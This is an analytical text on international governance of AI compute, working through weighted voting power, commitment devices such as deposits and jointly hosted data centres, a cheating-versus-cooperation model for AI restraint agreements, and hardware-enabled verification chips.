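### Votes weighted by compute

A group that pooled compute might give its strongest member more than one vote, since that member could otherwise refuse to join. Suppose A has 60 units of compute, B has 20, and C and D have 10 each. Each unit carries one vote, and a decision needs two-thirds of the total.

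Member A has 60% of the votes, but this understates its power. One way to measure a member's power is to list every combination of members that could pass a decision and count how many could not pass it without that member.

A decision needs 67 of the 100 votes. The winning combinations are AB, AC, AD, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is decisive in all seven. B is decisive only in AB, because in any larger combination the others could win without it. Likewise, C is decisive only in AC, and D only in AD. A therefore holds seven of the ten decisive positions, which gives it 70% of the voting power. B, C and D have 10% each, even though B has twice as much compute as C.

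If the members cap A's weight at 40 votes, the total falls to 80 and a decision needs 54. AC and AD now fail, with 50 votes each. The winning combinations are AB, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is decisive in all five, B in AB, ABC and ABD, and C and D only in ACD. This gives A 50% of the voting power, B 30%, and C and D 10% each.

| | No cap | A capped at 40 | A capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 100 | 80 | 60 |
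| Votes needed | 67 | 54 | 40 |
| A's power | 70% | 50% | 33% |
| B's power | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| C's and D's power | 10% each | 10% each | 17% each |
| Can the others pass a decision without A? | No | No | Yes |

Everything A loses under a cap of 40 goes to B. Without the cap, A needs any one partner, so it can make the three compete and choose the one that demands the least. With the cap, A needs either B or both C and D, so B can ask for more.

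A keeps its veto in both cases, because the other three have only 40 votes between them. They could outvote A only if its weight fell to 20, the same as B's, and a member with 60% of the compute is unlikely to accept that.

These percentages also treat every combination as equally likely. If there were no cap and C always voted with A, the two could pass anything, and B and D would have no influence. The voting rules also don't affect what A could do outside the group. If A dislikes a decision, it can leave with its 60 units, and the others know this when they vote.

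### Making departure more expensive

In the repeated game, the stronger member kept its promise only if the discount factor δ was at least 0.67. Several arrangements could lower this threshold by making it less advantageous to leave or cheat.

The simplest arrangement is a deposit. If the stronger member loses a deposit of 3 when it breaks the agreement, its one-period gain falls from 4 to 1, and its threshold becomes 1/3, the same as the weaker member's. But somebody has to hold the deposit where the stronger member can't take it back.

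*Designing institutions for global security* (Gupta 2012) proposes giving such a role to a neutral agency. In its example, five allies face a hostile state. The strongest would act alone and put in 4 units of effort, perhaps by invading, but the five together would do best with 1.9 units, perhaps through sanctions. Holding back would lower the strongest ally's payoff by 4.41. A second ally would then start to act on its own unless it received 1.21. The other three would each gain 10.29 from the restraint, so together they could easily provide the 5.62 needed to compensate both.

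The agency collects this money first and pays it only to allies that have kept to the plan. The strongest ally and the three that pay must all approve the plan in advance. The fifth has no vote, because it would rather let the strongest ally invade at its own expense. The scheme restrains the strongest member only while the payment is attractive enough, and it assumes the agency knows what restraint is worth to everyone.

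A minimum-participation clause makes an agreement lapse if too few members take part. In the restraint example, when A valued each idle unit at 0.8, B and C could each get 24 by leaving while the others carried on. If the agreement lapsed whenever anyone left, each would get nothing by leaving, and all three would stay even without payments. But if B left anyway, A and C would each still gain 4 by continuing, so they would be tempted to waive the clause.

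The clause puts no new pressure on A, because the agreement would have collapsed without A anyway. It can even give a large member more bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after countries responsible for a set share of industrialised countries' emissions had ratified it. Once the United States had refused, the remaining countries could not reach that share without Russia. Russia ratified the treaty in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

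Troops stationed abroad, such as those at American bases in Japan, make it harder for a protector to abandon an ally. But the protector can withdraw them, and the American review of forces in Europe shows how readily it can threaten to do so.

A data centre is much harder to bring home. Suppose A puts 20 of its 60 units into jointly owned data centres in the other members' countries. If everyone stays, the group still has 100 units. If A leaves, it keeps only 40 units and the others have 60, instead of the other way round. A might still leave, but it would no longer be stronger than the rest combined.

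CERN binds its strongest member to some extent. Its main accelerator lies under Switzerland and France, so Germany, the largest contributor, couldn't take its share of the tunnel with it if it left.

Compute is a less reliable hostage than a tunnel because A could refuse to supply spare parts or software updates, or order its companies to stop running the site. The chips also age quickly. If the members' own compute tripled in a year while the joint data centres stayed the same size, the joint share of the total would fall from 20% to about 8%. A would have to keep adding new chips, and could weaken the arrangement by stopping.

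The host governments could also misbehave, for example by seizing the chips while A was keeping its promises. Spreading the sites among B, C and D would reduce this risk, since no single host could take everything. A might still accept the remaining risk, for the reason Ikenberry gives, if the others would not make a long-term commitment to a partner that could leave without losing anything.

### What verification changes

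If members can detect cheating quickly, the cheater has less time to profit from it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed device for this purpose, the flexHEG, which is an additional processor sealed in with an AI chip. It would produce trustworthy evidence of what the chip had done and could also stop the chip from breaking agreed rules.

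In one model, two powers have agreed to restrain AI development, but each could secretly break the agreement. As soon as one detects a violation by the other, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. Cooperation is worth 1 to each power, winning the race safely is worth more than 1, and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe harms both powers and is also worth 0 to each.

The expected value of cheating is therefore the value of winning, times the chance that the race avoids a catastrophe, times the cheater's chance of winning. The agreement is stable if this product is less than 1. For example, if winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the cheater's chance of winning. A power will then keep its promise as long as that chance is below 1/1.35, or about 74%.

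| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Cheating pays above this chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Verification lowers a cheater's chance of winning. If two equal powers can detect each other's violations almost at once, the cheater gains hardly any lead and its chance stays near 50%, but the chance may be much higher if a secret project can run for a year.

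Aarne and Petrie also claim that cooperation is always stable if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. But their own condition gives a threshold of 1 minus that fraction. The claimed threshold is therefore too high for small prizes and too low for large ones. If winning is worth 1.5, the risk has to exceed 33%, not 67%. If winning is worth 4, it has to exceed 75%, not 25%.

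The model gives the least reason to expect cooperation from a power that is already ahead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join. But with the values in their main example it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and cooperating would be worth 1. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions that made cooperation worth more than 1.08.

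Better verification would remove the advantage of cheating in secret, but it wouldn't stop a leader with a big enough head start from racing openly.

Assuming that losing is as bad as a catastrophe also makes agreements look more stable than they are. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% threshold in the main example would fall to 61%. Real violations can also be partial, such as a refused inspection, and governments may not abandon a whole agreement over one.

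### Detecting violations or preventing them

If flexHEGs only reported violations, every member could still turn its chips to forbidden uses overnight. If the agreement then collapsed, a very fast race would follow.

The alternative is to build enforcement into the chips. Each chip would run firmware that an agreed group of states had approved and that expired after a set time. If a state left, its chips would eventually be left without valid firmware. They might then stop working, or fall back on basic rules that allowed ordinary uses but not the development of more advanced models. This would change the strongest member's outside option more than any voting rule would, because its 60 units would lose much of their value once it left.

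If one state found a way to disable the mechanism on its own chips, it could pull ahead of rivals whose chips were still restricted. If every approver had to agree, any of them could halt the industry by withholding its signature. If two out of three were enough, two could combine to make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie think major states would probably refuse a system that could shut them out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

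### What still had to be built

In April 2025 most of this system existed only as a proposal. Commercial security chips could provide some of the functions, but companies had not designed them to withstand attacks by governments. The sealed enclosure is probably the hardest part to trust, because engineers can't check physical defences as rigorously as they can check software or processor logic.

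Members would also worry about who designed the lock. If the strongest member supplied it, the others could reasonably suspect a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs design it together and justify every choice, or that each bloc supplies its own processor and the device locks if the two processors disagree. They think the extra cost could be tolerable, for example if security rose from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

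Inspectors would then have to watch the factories and test finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, testing one device in every thousand at random would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of them. A registry would have to track relevant chips, factories and data centres, and an international body would have to run or oversee the system.

None of this would deal with the millions of AI chips already in use that lack the mechanism. Members would have to register and monitor those chips separately until they became obsolete, and the strongest member would start with the most.
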